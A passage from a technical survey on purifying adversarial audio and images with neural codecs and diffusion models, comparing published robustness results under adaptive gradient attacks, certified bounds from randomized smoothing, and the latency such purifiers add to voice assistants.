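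With only the first codebook, all four inputs in the table decode to 1. This removes the perturbation in both cases, but it also shifts 0.62 by 0.38. Any input change that crosses a boundary moves the output by a full 1. More codebooks give more boundaries and smaller jumps, so the output follows the input more closely, including any perturbation.

Real codecs are more complicated than this, since their vectors have many dimensions and the encoder may shrink or magnify a perturbation before quantization.

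### Codecs in speaker verification

Bai and colleagues list codecs beside diffusion models among recent purifiers for speaker verification. Chen, Du and colleagues (2024) give the most detailed comparison of codecs for this task in *Neural Codec-based Adversarial Sample Detection for Speaker Verification*. They reasoned that a codec should discard a perturbation designed to be imperceptible, because it is redundant information. They used codecs mainly to detect attacks, by measuring how much the verifier's score changed after resynthesis, as Wu, Hsu and colleagues had done with vocoders. They also used the same verifier design, test recordings and attack (BIM, with no knowledge of the defense) as that earlier work.

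The experiments covered 15 variants of six open-source codecs. The table gives the percentage of attacked recordings detected when the system wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones. The attack budget was 10 on the 16-bit scale, or about 0.0003 of full amplitude.

| Resynthesis | Kilobits a second | Codebooks | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAC, 16 kHz | 6 | 12 | 97.9 |
| DAC, 24 kHz | 24 | 32 | 97.2 |
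| DAC, 44.1 kHz | 8 | 9 | 96.4 |
| FunCodec, best of six | 16 | 32 | 96.3 |
| SpeechTokenizer | 4 | 8 | 86.7 |
| AcademiCodec, best of three | 2 | 4 | 73.6 |
| AudioDec | 6.4 | 8 | 71.1 |
| EnCodec | 1.5 | 2 | 31.8 |
| Parallel WaveGAN (vocoder) | – | – | 94.8 |

EnCodec probably came last more because of its two-codebook setting than because of its design. At that setting, it distorted genuine speech so much that the score changes for genuine and attacked recordings overlapped. Chen, Du and colleagues also quote an earlier EnCodec result of 95.9% at a budget of 15.

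Bit rate doesn't explain the rest of the ranking. DAC detected almost as many attacks at 24 kilobits a second as at 6, and SpeechTokenizer did better than AudioDec with fewer bits. The codecs also differ in training data and network design, so the reason for DAC's lead is unclear.

At a budget of 15, DAC detected 99.3% of attacks, compared with 98.6% for the best earlier method, an ensemble of several purifiers. DAC missed half as many attacks as the ensemble.

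Codecs did less well as purifiers. The next table gives the EER in percent after resynthesis.

| Resynthesis | Clean | Budget 5 | Budget 10 | Budget 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 | 74.1 | 90.6 | 95.7 |
| Parallel WaveGAN | 3.4 | 30.4 | 52.2 | 65.8 |
| FunCodec, best detector of six | 3.5 | 27.9 | 51.0 | 66.2 |
| DAC, 16 kHz | 3.3 | 15.8 | 29.3 | 40.8 |

DAC is clearly a better purifier than the vocoder. It raises the error for genuine users by about 0.4 points, slightly less than the vocoder does, and its EER under attack is roughly half the vocoder's at the two smaller budgets. But an EER of 15.8% is still nearly five times the error on clean speech, under an attack that isn't designed to get through the codec and changes each sample by at most 0.00015. FunCodec barely improves on the vocoder, so replacing a continuous description with tokens doesn't by itself give better protection.

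### Speech recognition when the attacker ignores the codec

Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, studied how the number of codebooks affects a defended speech recognizer. They put EnCodec, DAC and Mimi, each with between 2 and 32 codebooks, in front of the small "base" versions of Whisper and wav2vec 2.0, another neural recognizer. They didn't retrain the codecs or the recognizers. (Researchers have also put EnCodec in front of audio-language models.)

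The recordings came from the clean test set of LibriSpeech. The non-adaptive attack used 1,000 of them, and the adaptive attacks used 500 of those. Every attack ran for 100 steps and was meant to produce any wrong transcript. Prescott and colleagues scaled each recording so that its loudest sample reached 1, so a perturbation with a budget of 0.001 is fainter relative to the speech than it would be on a quieter recording.

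The table gives the WER in percent under non-adaptive PGD at a budget of 0.001. The neural codecs and Opus, a conventional codec, ran at 4.4 or 4.5 kilobits a second. MP3 ran at its minimum of 8.

| Defense | Whisper | wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None, clean speech | 5.3 | 3.9 |
| None | 38.5 | 10.1 |
| MP3 | 19.6 | 17.5 |
| Opus | 19.2 | 16.7 |
| EnCodec, 6 codebooks | 10.5 | 5.7 |
| DAC, 6 codebooks | 11.1 | 6.3 |
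| Mimi, 32 codebooks | 8.9 | 5.2 |

All three neural codecs remove most of the damage. MP3 and Opus help Whisper much less and make wav2vec 2.0 perform worse than it does with no defense. The neural codecs also keep the sound closer to the clean recording, with PESQ scores of 2.5 to 3.3, compared with 1.4 to 1.5 for Opus and MP3.

As a control, Prescott and colleagues added uniform random noise within the same budgets. Without a codec, Whisper's WER stayed at 5.2% with noise of 0.001 and rose only to 6.1% at 0.02. With a codec, the WER was about the same on noisy recordings as on clean ones at every depth. The extra errors under attack therefore come from the pattern of the perturbation, not just its size.

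Under PGD, the WER often fell and then rose as the number of codebooks grew. With very few codebooks the codec damaged the speech, and with many it let more of the perturbation through, which is the same trade-off as in the scalar example.

The best number of codebooks is hard to transfer from one codec to another, however. Mimi produces only 12.5 vectors a second, so its 32 codebooks yield 400 tokens a second, fewer than the 450 that EnCodec produces with six. EnCodec was also trained only with 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 codebooks, so its training did not include the six-codebook setting in the table.

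### Why the codec gives no useful gradient

An adaptive attacker needs to know how a small change to the waveform affects the recognizer's loss. In the scalar example, every input between 0.5 and 0.85 gives an output of 0.7. The derivative is zero throughout that interval and undefined at its ends, where the output jumps. A codebook of vectors behaves the same way, because the closest entry stays the same until the input vector crosses a boundary.

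By the chain rule, the gradient at the waveform is the product of the derivatives of the recognizer, decoder, quantizer and encoder. The quantizer's derivative is zero almost everywhere, so the gradient is too, however vulnerable the recognizer is. Ordinary PGD through the codec therefore has no usable gradient.

Codec designers face the same obstacle, because an encoder that receives no gradient cannot learn. EnCodec and DAC get around it with the straight-through estimator, which treats the quantizer as the identity function on the backward pass and so passes the gradient to the encoder unchanged.

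Prescott and colleagues' first adaptive attack, BPDA with EOT, used the identity function as a cruder surrogate for the whole codec, encoder and decoder included. It averaged over eight copies of the input, each with slight Gaussian noise added, to smooth out the jumps at the boundaries.

The table gives Whisper's WER in percent under this attack. The first row is for PGD on the undefended recognizer.

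| Defense | Budget 0.005 | Budget 0.01 | Budget 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (PGD) | 76.8 | 82.1 | 95.5 |
| MP3 | 59.2 | 104.7 | 107.5 |
| Opus | 21.9 | 32.6 | 55.1 |
| EnCodec, 6 codebooks | 7.1 | 11.2 | 24.7 |
| DAC, 6 codebooks | 7.0 | 8.7 | 16.1 |
| Mimi, 32 codebooks | 7.0 | 10.8 | 23.2 |

With neural codecs, wav2vec 2.0 had a WER of 5.2% to 6.9% at the smallest of these budgets and 13.5% to 18.8% at the largest.

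These figures would make neural codecs one of the best defenses in the field, but they are unreliable because the adaptive attack must have failed. At a budget of 0.005, the attacker who knew about the codec pushed Whisper's WER to about 7%, while the attacker who didn't know had reached 8.9% to 11.1% with a fifth of the budget. An attacker who knows more should not do worse. Prescott and colleagues also found direct evidence that the attack failed. The loss it was supposed to raise had moved only modestly, even at the larger budgets. In tests on 50 recordings, changing the number of noisy copies, the amount of noise or the number of steps made no real difference.

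The identity surrogate can mislead when the codec quantizes vectors. Crossing a boundary moves the output to a neighboring codebook entry, which may lie in quite a different direction from the attacker's push. With single numbers, the surrogate at least gets the sign right, because raising the input never lowers the output. The surrogate also ignores the encoder and decoder, and the new waveform may not line up with the old one, as with vocoders.

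### An attack that uses the codebooks

The second adaptive attack, SoftVQ-PGD, replaces the hard choice of an entry with a weighted average of all entries in the codebook. The weight of entry e_j in stage k is

w_j = exp(−‖r_k − e_j‖² / τ) / Σ_l exp(−‖r_k − e_l‖² / τ)

and the relaxed output of the stage is Σ w_j × e_j. The temperature τ controls how sharp the choice is. As it approaches zero, nearly all the weight falls on the closest entry and the relaxed quantizer behaves like the real one.

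In the scalar example with τ = 0.01, the input 0.84 gives 0.81 instead of 0.7, and 0.87 gives 0.93 instead of 1.0. Between these inputs the output rises about four times as fast as the input, so the gradient shows that a small change to the input has an unusually large effect here. At 0.62, the gradient is practically zero because no boundary is near. The identity surrogate would give a slope of 1 in both places.

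A higher temperature gives a usable gradient even far from any boundary, but it makes the relaxed codec less like the real one. SoftVQ-PGD therefore starts at a temperature of about 1.0 and lowers it to 0.1 during the attack. Gradients also pass through the actual encoder and decoder. The attacker uses the relaxed codec only to find the perturbation, and Prescott and colleagues measured the WER with the original codec.

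This attack raised its loss much further than the identity surrogate did. At a budget of 0.005, it generally gave the highest WER of the three attacks, with the largest increases at shallow and intermediate depths. The U-shaped curve largely disappeared, and for most pairs of codec and recognizer, the WER stayed level or fell as the number of codebooks grew. DAC with Whisper was an exception.

This may be because, as in the scalar example, a codec with few codebooks has few boundaries but each crossing changes the output a lot, which helps an attacker who can find the boundaries. An engineer who chose six codebooks because they did best under PGD would be tuning the defense to an attacker who doesn't know about it.

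The paper's revisions illustrate how much the codecs' measured robustness depends on the attack. The abstract of its first version stated that the codecs' gains persisted under adaptive attack. The current version attributes the strong results under BPDA to poor optimization and concludes only that codecs can help under specific threat models.

It is less clear which part of SoftVQ-PGD made the difference. Unlike the identity surrogate, the attack both relaxes the quantizer and uses the true gradients of the encoder and decoder. An attack with the codec's own training gradient, which treats only the quantizer as the identity, would separate the effects of these two changes. It would also be easy to run, because the training code for these codecs already computes that gradient.

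A stronger attack may well exist. Prescott and colleagues used one temperature schedule for every codec and depth and don't present the results as a worst case. DAC, unlike EnCodec, scales its vectors to unit length before it looks for the closest entry, so the same temperature can concentrate the choice on one entry in one codec and spread it over several in the other. Prescott and colleagues also left targeted attacks to future work. Forcing a particular sentence through a codec should be harder than causing errors, as it was with vocoders.

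### Evidence from image codecs

Compression has been studied for longer as a defense for image classifiers, and the results are not encouraging. An early study found JPEG compression very effective, but other researchers later bypassed it entirely using a differentiable version of JPEG. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) ran adaptive attacks on JPEG and several learned image codecs. Of the approaches they tried, using the codec's own gradient and using a network trained to imitate the codec worked best. An identity surrogate was less effective, which is consistent with its weak performance on speech.

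Räber and colleagues found that codecs which produce realistic images are harder to attack. When the attack could change the image by up to 8 brightness levels out of 255, a standard ImageNet classifier was 0.2% accurate on images compressed with JPEG. With CRDR, a learned codec with an adjustable level of realism, accuracy was 8.6% at the low setting and 21.2% at the high one. They argue that a realistic codec adds plausible detail, such as the texture of leaves, which obscures the perturbation and keeps the image close to the kind the classifier was trained on. They report that unusable gradients don't account for the difference.

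EnCodec, DAC and Mimi would count as realistic codecs by this standard, since their training rewards audio that a second network classifies as real. This may be an advantage over MP3 and Opus. But realism only made the attacks on images harder and did not stop them. When Räber and colleagues doubled the allowed perturbation to 16 brightness levels, the classifier's accuracy was at most 8% with every codec they tested, and most of their attacks ran for only ten steps.

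## Attacks that compute gradients through a diffusion purifier

Every operation in a diffusion purifier is differentiable, unlike a codec's quantizer, which has a gradient of zero. An attacker with the purifier's weights can therefore, in principle, compute the true gradient. Early evaluations mostly used approximate gradients, and the purifiers' measured robustness fell sharply when later evaluations used more accurate ones.

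### The gradient as a product

Write one reverse step as x_{n−1} = D_n(x_n, z_n), where D_n is the step formula AudioPure uses and z_n is the fresh noise. The Jacobian J_n is the matrix of derivatives of every sample of x_{n−1} with respect to every sample of x_n:

J_n = (1/√α_n) × (I − (β_n / √(1 − ᾱ_n)) × ∂ε_θ/∂x_n)

Here I is the identity matrix. Let g be the gradient of the attacker's loss at the purified recording. The chain rule then gives the gradient at the incoming recording:

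∇L = √ᾱ_{n*} × J_{n*}ᵀ × … × J_2ᵀ × J_1ᵀ × g

The factor √ᾱ_{n*} comes from the initial noising. For a one-second clip, each J_n has 256 million entries, but the attacker never computes the full matrix. Backpropagation works through the product from right to left, multiplying a vector by each J_nᵀ with a single backward pass through the network.

In the Gaussian toy model, this product multiplies each direction by k, the share of a perturbation in that direction that survives purification. An attacker can therefore use the gradient to find directions in which a perturbation will survive.

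An inaccurate gradient makes a defense look stronger than it is, because the attack misses perturbations that would have worked. If the attacker takes a small step of length r at an angle θ to the true gradient, the loss L rises by about r × ‖∇L‖ × cos θ. At 60 degrees the increase is half what it could be, and at 90 degrees it is zero.

### Memory and the ways around it

To multiply by J_nᵀ, backpropagation needs the intermediate values the network computed while processing x_n. Storing these values for every step takes memory proportional to the number of steps. DiffPure runs about 100 reverse steps for each CIFAR-10 image. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) attacked a related purifier with up to 1,500 steps. Beyond 150 steps, ordinary backpropagation for a single image no longer fit in their graphics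 card's memory.

Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method to compute gradients through DiffPure. The method treats purification as a continuous process and runs a solver backward from the purified output, reconstructing each earlier state and updating the gradient along the way. This keeps memory use constant. The gradient would be exact in continuous time, but a real solver takes finite steps, so the reconstructed states can drift from the ones the purifier went through. When they do, the attacker multiplies by slightly wrong Jacobians.

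*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) shows that testing with adjoint gradients can overstate a defense's robustness, using SODEF, a defense that doesn't use diffusion, as an example. The classifier alone had 53.69% accuracy under attack. With SODEF, accuracy was 57.76% when the attacker used adjoint gradients, but 49.28% when the attacker computed gradients directly, so SODEF had made the classifier easier to attack.

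Recomputation, or gradient checkpointing, gives exact gradients. The attacker stores only the states x_n and the noise, then works backward through the steps, rerunning each one to recover its internal values and discarding those values before the next. Du and colleagues measured constant memory use and about twice the computing time.

The remaining errors come from faulty code. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (*DiffBreak*, 2024) found several in earlier attacks. For example, a popular solver library rounds its time values, so rerunning a step can call the network at a slightly different noise level from the original run. Some purifiers also use the incoming image to guide every step, and earlier code left out the gradient through this guidance.

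When the attacker doesn't have enough memory to differentiate through the full process, Lee and Kim recommend differentiating directly through a shorter one that removes the same total noise in fewer, larger steps. This gives the gradient of a slightly different purifier, but in their tests it worked much better than the adjoint method.

The identity surrogate skips the Jacobians. It suits filters and compression, whose output stays close to the input. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) shows that diffusion changes the structure of a clean image much more than blurring or JPEG does, so the identity is a poor match for diffusion. In the toy model, the surrogate sets every k to 1, so the attacker wastes much of the budget on directions that the denoiser erases.

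A trained imitation of the purifier can fail too. When Räber and colleagues used one to attack a diffusion purifier, the attack did no better than random noise. They suspect the imitation couldn't capture how much the purifier's output varies from run to run.

### Randomness in the attack and in the score

The noise z_n is added in each step, so it doesn't appear in J_n, but it changes the next state and therefore the later Jacobians. Two runs on the same input therefore give different gradients. EOT averages the gradients over N runs. The random error of the average shrinks as 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many runs. A 100-step attack on DiffPure with 20 runs per step and 100 forward passes per run needs 100 × 20 × 100 = 200,000 forward passes for one image.

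Averaging doesn't remove systematic error. A hundred adjoint gradients with the same bias average to a precise but biased gradient.

Even an accurate average gradient may not be the best direction to follow. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *DiffHammer* that averaging over all runs mixes conflicting gradients, so they concentrate on the runs most vulnerable to attack. When Kassis and colleagues repeated this attack with corrected gradients, it lowered DiffPure's accuracy to 38.28%, compared with 39.45% for plain averaging, a difference of three images out of 256. It did clearly worse than plain averaging on another purifier, so accurate gradients seem to matter more than selecting runs.

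Because purification is random, robust accuracy also depends on whether the attacker can retry and whether the defender takes a majority vote over several runs. Suppose that a defended classifier gets an attacked input wrong on 16% of runs. An attacker who can submit the input ten times has a 1 − 0.84¹⁰ = 83% chance of at least one success, but a majority vote over ten runs would nearly always give the right answer.

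Scoring can also make an attack look stronger than it is. If the experimenter stops as soon as any intermediate version fools one purification run, a chance result counts as a success. *DiffAttack* (2023), which adds losses at intermediate steps of the purifier, originally reported an accuracy of 46.88% for DiffPure. When Du and colleagues ran the attack and tested each final image with 50 fresh purifications, accuracy was 61.57%.

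### How DiffPure's figures fell

The table gives DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent, when the attacker can change each pixel value by up to 8 levels out of 255. "Shorter process" refers to Lee and Kim's surrogate, and "exact" refers to recomputation.

| Evaluation | Gradient | Scoring | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint | One purification | 70.64 |
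| Lee and Kim | Identity | Mean of five runs | 81.45 |
| Lee and Kim | Adjoint | Mean of five runs | 74.38 |
| Lee and Kim | Shorter process | Mean of five runs | 46.84 |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | One purification | 48.05 |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | All of 20 must be right | 30.86 |
| Kassis and colleagues, larger classifier | Exact | All of 10 must be right | 17.19 |
| Kassis and colleagues, larger classifier | Exact | Majority of 10 | 39.45 |
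| Du and colleagues | Identity | Average of 50 | 86.08 |
| Du and colleagues | Exact | Average of 50 | 41.76 |

The effect of the gradient is clearest in Lee and Kim's rows, where replacing the adjoint gradient with that of the shorter process lowered DiffPure's accuracy by 27 points. The choice of attack also mattered. Nie and colleagues had used AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, which left 63.60% accuracy even with the better gradient, compared with 46.84% for PGD with EOT.

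The lowest figure in the table, 17.19%, comes from a test that gave the attacker many chances to get lucky, because Kassis and colleagues tried ten purifications at every attack step and stopped at the first error. This fairly models an attacker who can keep resubmitting, but not one who gets a single try. Their majority-vote result is less sensitive to luck and is within three points of what Du and colleagues found with fresh draws and a different classifier. About 40% seems a sound estimate of DiffPure's accuracy with voting.

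*ADBM* (2024) reports a similar accuracy of 45.83% under PGD with exact gradients and many EOT runs. With DDIM, a sampler whose reverse steps normally add no noise, accuracy was 41.21%. In Nie and colleagues' adjoint tests, making the reverse process deterministic had lowered accuracy by 31 points. The two comparisons differ in other ways, but much of the protection that seemed to come from random reverse steps may have been due to errors in the attack's gradients.

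These results undo DiffPure's original advantage. At 40% to 48%, it is well behind the adversarially trained classifier's 65.24%.

The pattern is the same on ImageNet at a budget of 4 levels out of 255. Du and colleagues measured 22% accuracy for one classifier and 34% for another, compared with the 40.93% and 44.39% that Nie and colleagues had reported. Du and colleagues tested only 100 images, so each of their figures has a margin of error of eight or nine points. Kassis and colleagues got 29.69% for the second classifier with voting, and 12.11% when the classifier had to be right after all eight purifications.

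DiffPure is more robust to small L2 perturbations. On CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget of 0.5, it kept 77.65% accuracy against attacks using Du and colleagues' exact gradients. That budget is much tighter than one that lets every pixel value move by 8 levels, which would give an L2 size of 1.74.

Kassis and colleagues also built an attack that doesn't limit how much each pixel can change. It makes smooth, low-frequency perturbations by changing neighboring pixels together, and uses a learned measure of visual similarity to keep them hard to see. The attack cut DiffPure's accuracy to about 3% on CIFAR-10 and to zero on ImageNet, even with voting. They argue that smooth changes survive the purifier's noise, which easily masks abrupt changes to single pixels.

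Kassis and colleagues support their results with a theorem that an attacker who follows the gradient effectively steers the diffusion model itself toward adversarial outputs. They describe this as changing the model's weights, although the weights stay fixed and only the input changes. The theorem explains why one can't assume that the purifier will return natural images, but it doesn't show how far an attack will succeed, so the experiments are stronger evidence. Kassis and colleagues expect speech purifiers to have the same weakness because the argument depends only on the diffusion process.

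### Defenders' replies

Some defenders retrain the diffusion model. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* adds adversarial perturbations to the training data, so that the model learns to remove them and depends less on randomness. ADBM also trains its model for purification. Part of the original appeal of purification was that a defender could use a ready-made diffusion model that had never seen an attack, and retraining gives that up.

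Other defenses change the purification process. Lee and Kim purify the image several times with gradually changing amounts of noise, which improved robustness in their own stronger tests. MimicDiffusion starts from pure noise and uses the incoming image only as guidance. Its reported accuracy under adaptive attack was about 92%, but computing the gradient through the guidance requires second derivatives, which standard software omits by default. When Kassis and colleagues included them, accuracy fell to 25.78% with voting and to 2.73% when all 128 purified copies had to be classified correctly.

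*TARO* (2026) confirms that the low-frequency attack reduces a version of DiffPure to 0% on CIFAR-10, and reports that its own purifier resists the attack much better. Given what happened to MimicDiffusion, it would be wise to wait for an outside group to attack TARO before relying on that result.

### AudioPure's evaluation

Wu and colleagues tested AudioPure in 2022 and 2023, before most of this work on images, and their evaluation was thorough for its time. The attacker optimized through the purifier for 10 to 150 steps, and accuracy leveled off after about 70. Larger EOT sizes made almost no difference. Accuracy fell to zero once the budget was large enough, as it should if the gradients carry useful information.

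But the gradients came from the adjoint method, and Wu and colleagues don't report checking them against direct backpropagation. An attack with biased gradients also levels off, so leveling off doesn't show that an attack has found the best perturbation. A larger EOT size wouldn't correct such a bias.

The adjoint method may suit AudioPure especially poorly. It works best when each step changes the state only slightly, but AudioPure has just three steps, in which the noise level falls from 0.0245 to 0.0173, 0.0100 and then zero. The method is also hardly necessary here, because backpropagation through three steps takes about 3% of the memory needed for 100 steps of the same network. An attack with 100 iterations and 20 EOT runs per iteration takes 6,000 forward passes, compared with 200,000 for a 100-step purifier. DiffAttack similarly argues that image purifiers with few steps are more vulnerable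 because their gradients are easier to compute.

Wu and colleagues' two black-box attacks avoid the gradient problem but have other limits. FAKEBOB, which left 86% accuracy, estimates gradients by comparing the system's responses to many slightly altered recordings. It makes about 40,000 queries per clip (200 iterations of 200 samples each). The purifier's random noise also changes these responses, so small differences between recordings are hard to measure. FAKEBOB is a fairly weak attack even without a purifier, since the undefended classifier still got 21% of clips right under it, compared with 1% under white-box PGD.

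The transfer attack works in three stages:

1. The attacker submits recordings to the defended system and collects its output scores.
2. The attacker trains a substitute classifier to reproduce those scores.
3. The attacker builds perturbations against the substitute and sends the results to the real system.

With n* = 1, the substitute agreed with the defended system on every test clip. Its perturbations cut the undefended classifier's accuracy to 22% but left the defended system at 99%. With n* = 5, the accuracies were 58% and 94%. The test's weakness is that the substitute contains no purifier. It learned which digit the defended system assigns to ordinary speech, which reveals little about how the purifier responds to a perturbation. The result is better evidence about attackers who don't know about the defense than about adaptive ones.

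Wu and colleagues give one accuracy figure for each attack and don't test resubmission. An attacker can replay a recorded voice command many times, so the chance of at least one error in ten tries would be more informative.

The image results don't show how far AudioPure's 84% would fall under an exact attack, but a comparison of noise levels suggests they are relevant. In AudioPure, the largest perturbation at the standard budget has an L2 norm about ten times the standard deviation of the added noise. The ratio is also about ten for DiffPure on CIFAR-10, using the standard noise schedule and pixel values scaled from −1 to 1. By this measure, the noise hides a perturbation equally well in both purifiers. A fall as large as DiffPure's would put AudioPure below the adversarially trained classifier's 71%.

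There is little independent evidence on speech. The student rerun suggests a large fall but is too weak a source to settle the question. Bai and colleagues nearly tripled the EER of a speaker verifier defended by AudioPure by using gradients through the whole defended system. No one appears to have published a re-evaluation on spoken digits with exact gradients and many EOT runs, though it would take fairly little compute.

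Speech papers still use approximate gradients. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* used the identity surrogate for its adaptive attack in 2026, because backpropagation through its purifier, DGAP, took too much computation. The surrogate approximates simple quantization much better than it does diffusion, so the test probably favored the diffusion purifiers. Quantization still outperformed DGAP on AASIST, and a better attack could well widen that gap.

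### What randomized smoothing can prove

Attacks can only give an upper bound on robustness, while randomized smoothing gives a lower bound that holds against every attack within a stated limit. The defender classifies many copies of the input, each with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and returns the most frequent label.

Suppose that this label appears with probability p, and that p is above one half. Moving the input by a perturbation of L2 size r can't lower that probability below

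Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The label keeps its majority as long as this stays above one half, so no perturbation smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the answer. With σ = 0.5, certifying a radius of 0.25 requires 69% of the noisy copies to agree, and a radius of 1.0 requires 98%. The proof uses only the properties of Gaussian noise, so it doesn't matter how the attacker finds the perturbation or how accurate the gradients are.

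An ordinary classifier does badly on such noisy input. One remedy is to train it on noisy speech, and another is to put a denoiser in front of it. Wu and colleagues used DiffWave as the denoiser. They scaled each noisy copy to match the diffusion step with the same noise level, and estimated the clean recording in one pass:

x̂_0 = (x_n − √(1 − ᾱ_n) × ε_θ(x_n, n)) / √ᾱ_n

The certification used 100,000 noise samples. Certified accuracy is the share of clips that the system labels correctly, with a proof that no perturbation within the radius changes the label. The table shows this share in percent for spoken digits at noise level 0.5.

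| Classifier | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30 | 21 | 12 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Trained on noisy speech | 49 | 39 | 33 | 23 | 14 | 6 | 3 |
| Ordinary, with DiffWave denoising | 45 | 40 | 35 | 27 | 21 | 17 | 13 |

Without any perturbation, training on noisy speech does slightly better than denoising. The two are about equal at a radius of 0.25, and denoising leads by seven points at a radius of 1.0. At a noise level of 1.0, denoising leads at every radius, but its accuracy is only 27% at radius 0 and 12% at radius 1.0.

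The radius of 0.25 almost matches the L2 budget of 0.253 in the attack experiments. On a one-second clip it also covers nearly every perturbation within the L-infinity budget of 0.002. But the certified 40% and the 84% measured under attack describe two different systems, so AudioPure's true robust accuracy need not lie between them. The certified system adds at least 20 times as much noise as AudioPure does by default, denoises in one pass and takes a vote. (This treats σ as a standard deviation, as is usual. The AudioPure paper's appendix writes the noise as √σ × z, which would make 0.5 a variance and the noise stronger still.) Speech at an ordinary level is about 17 dB quieter than noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, which explains why the certified system gets fewer than half of unattacked digits right.

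Certifying AudioPure at its default noise level isn't practical. With σ = 0.0245, a radius of 0.253 is again about ten standard deviations, and the formula would require the wrong label to appear in fewer than one in 10²⁴ runs, which no feasible number of samples could establish. Useful certificates need loud noise, which destroys much of the speech.

The certificate also covers only changes up to a certain L2 size, so it doesn't cover a larger perturbation that loud speech hides from the listener, or a slight shift in timing, which can change most audio samples a lot. The guarantee applies only if the deployed system uses the voting procedure, which takes far more computation than most live services could handle. Because the certificate is estimated from random samples, it also has a small chance of being wrong.

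The proof also requires one label to win a majority, which is natural when the system chooses among ten digits. The same reasoning could apply to a speaker verifier with a fixed threshold, which has only two labels, accept and reject. A speech recognizer, however, may give a different transcript for nearly every noisy copy of a long sentence. If no transcript appears in more than half of the runs, none can be certified. A defender could sort the transcripts into fixed categories, such as whether they contain a certain command, but the certificate would then cover only the category, not the words.

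## Added delay, and what the denoising step contributes

A purifier processes every recording, attacked or not, so it delays every response. In a diffusion purifier, the denoising network accounts for most of that delay, and denoising may not always add enough protection to justify it. Bai and colleagues found that adding noise to speech without removing it protected a speaker verifier about as well as the full AudioPure did, at least against attackers who did not account for the purifier.

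### Computing time and waiting time

A purifier that needs the whole utterance has to wait for the speaker to stop before it can compute anything. For an utterance of T seconds, it then adds a delay of

RTF × T

after the last word. A purifier that works on blocks of B seconds can process the earlier blocks while the person is still talking. If its RTF is below 1, only the last block is left at the end, and the added delay is about RTF × B. If its RTF is above 1, the purifier falls further behind with every block.

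Short blocks reduce the delay but give the purifier less context. DiffWave, the network in AudioPure, uses the audio on both sides of each sample. At the end of a block, it must either wait for the audio that follows or process the block without it.

A whole-utterance purifier also delays the model that follows it. Many voice systems encode speech as it arrives, so most of the encoding is done by the time the speaker stops. With the purifier in front, they can't start encoding until the purifier has finished.

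### AudioPure's running times

Wu and colleagues timed AudioPure on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, using 100 clips of about one second each. The table gives the average time per clip, including classification.

| n* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 1.48 | 2.01 | 2.68 |

The first denoising step takes 0.46 seconds and each further step takes about 0.24 seconds, so roughly half of the first step's time must be fixed overhead from running the purifier.

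At these speeds, the purifier barely keeps up with live speech when it uses three steps. It alone takes 0.92 seconds to process each one-second block, which the user would have to wait after the last word. With five steps, each block takes 1.38 seconds, so the purifier would finish a ten-second request 4.8 seconds after the speaker stopped.

Bai and colleagues reported much faster times on the same model of card, with RTFs of 0.078 for one step, 0.133 for two and 0.212 for three, including the speaker verifier. The three-step RTF is about a fifth of the one implied by Wu and colleagues' figures. Longer recordings probably explain part of the difference, since a graphics card processes them more efficiently and the fixed processing time is spread over more audio. On an L40S, a data-center card, the RTFs fell to 0.050, 0.091 and 0.132.

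Adding plain noise and running the verifier had an RTF of 0.006 on the L40S, so the purifier accounts for nearly all the remaining time. For a five-second request purified in one piece, AudioPure would add about 0.22 seconds with one step and 0.63 seconds with three. The neural codecs in the same study would add about 0.06 seconds.

### What a voice assistant can absorb

The *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, lists how long voice models take to start speaking an answer. The fastest is Raon SpeechChat at 0.04 seconds, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Live at 0.39 and Deepslate Opal at 0.44. For a five-second request, one step of AudioPure would raise Gemini's time to about 0.61 seconds, three steps to 1.02, and a codec to 0.45. These estimates are optimistic because they assume an L40S with no other work and ignore any encoding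 that could no longer overlap with the speech.

*OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* puts the useful limit for real-time conversation at about half a second and reports that OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 takes 2.33 seconds at its high-effort setting. Adding one diffusion step would push Gemini 4 Live slightly over that limit. It would matter less for GPT-Realtime-2, which is already well over it.

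Users seem to notice such differences. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that people generally preferred models that responded sooner. A model with a 0.96-second delay had a preference rating of 1,046, compared with 914 for one at 1.14 seconds and 699 for one at 1.54 seconds. The models also differ in other ways, so speed may explain only part of the gap in ratings.

Some newer systems can't use whole-utterance purification. GPT-Live-1, described in OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, can listen and speak at the same time. It has to detect an interruption as it happens, so any purifier in front of it must work on short blocks. Live translation that keeps pace with the speaker has the same constraint.

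Codecs have an advantage here because several were designed for live calls. SoundStream and the 24 kHz version of EnCodec need no future audio and produce a vector for every 13 milliseconds of sound, while Mimi produces one every 80 milliseconds. EnCodec and Mimi both did well in Prescott and colleagues' non-adaptive tests, so a codec purifier for live speech is feasible, although codecs remain weak against better adaptive attacks.

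### Faster diffusion

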